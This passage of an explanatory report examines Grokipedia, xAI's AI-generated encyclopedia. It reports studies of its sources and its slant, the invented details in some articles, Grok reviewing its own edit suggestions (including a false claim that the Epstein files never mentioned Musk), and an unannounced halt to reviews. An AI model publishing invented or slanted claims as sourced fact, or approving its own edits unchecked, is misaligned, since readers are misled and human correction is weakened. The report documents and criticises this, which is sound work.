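Grok also cited itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 citations to conversations between X users and Grok, more than twice as many as to Wikipedia and all its sister sites combined. The article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites, for one sentence, a conversation in which a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer ended with a warning that some of the dirt was speculative. A reader who sees the claim in an encyclopedia with a numbered source could easily mistake it for a checked fact, although its only source is Grok.

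*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) compares the kinds of sources that Grokipedia and Wikipedia cite. It covers 72 subjects from Wikipedia's 100 most-revised articles. A language model sorted almost 60,000 citations into eight categories, such as academic work, government documents and journalism. Grokipedia cited much less academic work than Wikipedia, and more material from civic organizations and private individuals.

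A later version of the study covers 1,000 pairs of articles and finds the same pattern. Academic work made up about 27% of Wikipedia's citations and 10% of Grokipedia's. The share of posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was almost five times as large on Grokipedia. The gap in academic sources was widest in history and society (36% on Wikipedia against 14% on Grokipedia) and narrower in science and technology (35% against 25%).

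Triedman and Mantzarlis seem to contradict this. They found that 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. This is probably because Wikipedia's editors cite many scholarly books, often without a link or through Google Books, and a ranking of websites doesn't count those as academic. Neither study tested whether the articles were true. How reliable a source is also depends on the claim it supports, since a musician's own post may be the best source for her tour dates but a poor one for the causes of a war.

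### Invented details and other mistakes

Bill Adair was unusually well placed to judge Grokipedia, because he created the fact-checking site PolitiFact and Grokipedia has two articles about him. He found 32 errors in the 5,600-word article titled "Bill Adair (journalist)". Wikipedia's article about him has none, but it is only 700 words long.

Only seven of the 32 were hallucinations, by which Adair means details that Grok seemed to have made up. One was an award from Manhattan College that he never won. Another was the claim that PolitiFact started by checking statements in a race for mayor of Tampa.

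The second article, "Bill Adair", merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. In this version, he spent 19 years in the minor leagues and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970 before studying journalism and winning a Pulitzer Prize. Grok could have made this mistake from accurate sources. Rating those sources better wouldn't have helped, because Grok needed to distinguish the two people they described. NELL's developers dealt with a simpler form of the problem when they separated the word "apple" from the things it can mean.

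Other errors came from sources that don't support the claim, or that support it but are wrong. Grokipedia copied Wikipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist and added that her father died in May 2021. PolitiFact followed the citation to a ranking of songs from 2017, when he was still alive. A program could have rejected that citation by comparing the ranking's date with the date given for his death.

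A checker that only compares an article with its source would have missed an error in Grokipedia's original article about Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online influence. The article claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta writes that this is false, but that Grok took the claim from a source rather than making it up. Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking information online, similarly advises people to stop assuming that every AI error is a hallucination.

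In several of these cases, Grok added errors to accurate text it had taken from elsewhere. Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, describes the same problem in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026). He says the basic facts in his entry are accurate, as are some minor additions, such as the honors he received with his degree, but Grok also added false claims with a conservative slant. People are more likely to write about their entry if it is bad, so these examples can't show how common such errors are.

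Adair credits Grok with being good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and summarizing them. It added context that Wikipedia lacked, and he thinks it can bring balance to articles that need it. For example, Wikipedia's article about him includes no criticism of his work. He suggests that Wikipedia's overworked editors could use AI for this kind of research and still decide what goes into the article.

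### How accurate and how neutral it is

Saeed and Razniewski ran a larger test of accuracy. They had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write articles without looking anything up, and compared them with Grokipedia's on 1,000 subjects taken from Wikipedia's most-edited articles. A second model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia and 133 selected websites.

The articles written from memory were more accurate than Grokipedia's. Checking claims against Wikipedia should have helped Grokipedia, if anything, because its text is much closer to Wikipedia's. But the researchers were testing their own system against a rival, and their checker was a small model. A low score also doesn't mean the unsupported claims are false. In their wider collection of articles by gpt-5-mini, the evidence was insufficient for 30.5% of claims on subjects Wikipedia covers and contradicted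 only 1.2%.

Many of the "errors" that Musk wanted to remove were matters of political slant. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, had four language models judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. So Grok, when asked, could detect a slant that its own encyclopedia had published. The models also found that Grokipedia favored politicians on the economic right and that Wikipedia favored socially liberal ones, which gives some support to Musk's complaint about Wikipedia.

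*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared politicians' biographies on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether its author supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, Grokipedia's biography was further to the right than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans, but for only 53% of Democrats. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had more conservative biographies, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. For the most liberal politicians, Grokipedia's biographies were further to the left than Wikipedia's.

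They found no extra shift for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money. Their program can't reliably distinguish a sentence that takes a politician's side from one that describes the politician's views, so some of the effect may come from Grokipedia writing more about those views. The site appears to have been partly rewritten in March, but the average shift for the same politicians in November was almost exactly the same as in February.

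### An editor that reviews its own suggestions

Readers can't edit Grokipedia themselves, so they propose changes through a form and Grok decides whether to make them. An experienced Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 changes told Savage (2026, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*) that users cite sources and try to persuade the AI. An author writing in Prospect had to do this after Grok invented a subtitle for his first book. He supplied a citation, but Grok still had to check it and make the change.

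The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, found that by early 2026 more than three-quarters of the suggestions came from Grok itself (CJR, *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*, 2026). Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people, so it did not obviously favor its own.

But some of Grok's suggestions were false. On January 31, the day after the US government released a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him. The new batch mentioned him several times. Checking an up-to-date source would have exposed the error, but asking Grok again might not have.

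### The halt in April 2026

Grokipedia apparently stopped updating on April 24, 2026, and xAI did not announce it. DiResta and Robertson discovered the halt that summer after noticing that some suggested edits had been waiting for more than six weeks (*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, 2026). Earlier in the year, the typical wait was about three minutes.

At first they suspected that Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they suggested an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX had started selling shares to the public in June, but nothing happened. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. On the page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 edits on April 24 and none since. To rule out changes that the public log didn't show, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and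 after that date and found that the text of every page was the same.

Grok's own suggestions had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which suggests that xAI had been shutting the system down, although the company gave no reason. Spam doesn't explain the halt, because users had labeled 97% of the suggestions as factual updates, and Grok had approved 76.5% of these before April.

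The log of past decisions had become unreliable too. The rewrite in March broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the system then relabeled many accepted edits as rejected. On the page about the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits appeared as rejected, even though their content seemed to be in the article.

People had been doing a good deal of the correcting on Grokipedia. Thirteen users had submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions, about 43% of all human suggestions. Volunteers kept submitting corrections that no person or machine was reading. NELL also depended on a few people to point out its mistakes, but its developers wanted their help and reported how much they used.

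Adair reports that Grokipedia resumed updating in late September. Koch and Posztos wrote in November that it had not reviewed users' edits since about April, but their source is DiResta and Robertson's August article.

### Other chatbots that cite Grokipedia

Meanwhile, other AI systems had begun to use Grokipedia as a source. According to DiResta and Robertson, Ahrefs, a company that analyzes web searches, counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers by March 2026, most of them in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many.

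The Guardian asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.2, more than a dozen questions in January 2026. ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times*. It did not cite Grokipedia when testers asked it to repeat well-known misinformation, such as false claims about the attack on the US Capitol, but it did on more obscure subjects, including a debunked claim about the historian Richard Evans' work as an expert witness. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on subjects such as Scottish ales. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's search draws on a broad range of sources and shows users which ones it used.

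Data voids could explain this pattern, as they may explain why chatbots cite the Pravda network. In *Wikipedia founder Jimmy Wales sees no threat from Musk's Grokipedia* (Sen and Strumpf, 2026), Wales, who is hardly a neutral judge, says that language models hallucinate more on more obscure subjects. If he is right, chatbots rely on Grokipedia most where it is least reliable. Its confident style makes its unreliability harder to notice. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia and the risks of invented knowledge*, the researcher Taha Yasseri warns that "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

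A claim could now start in a conversation with Grok, be added to Grokipedia and then appear in an answer from ChatGPT. Someone who found it in all three places would still have only Grok as a source.

### Whether xAI retrained Grok on the corrected text

Musk announced in 2025 that Grok would learn from the corrected text. Grok has since written millions of articles, but there is no public confirmation that any version of Grok has trained on them. In a Lawfare discussion in August 2026, DiResta still treated it as an open question whether Grokipedia was entering training or search data. The articles could also end up in other companies' training data without anyone planning it, because they are on the open web and Triedman and Mantzarlis have published nearly all of the original ones for download.

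Outsiders would find it hard to tell from Grok's answers whether it was trained on Grokipedia, because so much of Grokipedia repeats Wikipedia that a model trained on either would give mostly the same answers. The best clues would be mistakes that appear only in Grokipedia, such as its claim that Bill Adair spent years in minor league baseball before he founded PolitiFact. If Grok repeated that claim, it might have learned it in training. But it might also have looked up the article, so a researcher would have to ask with web search turned off.
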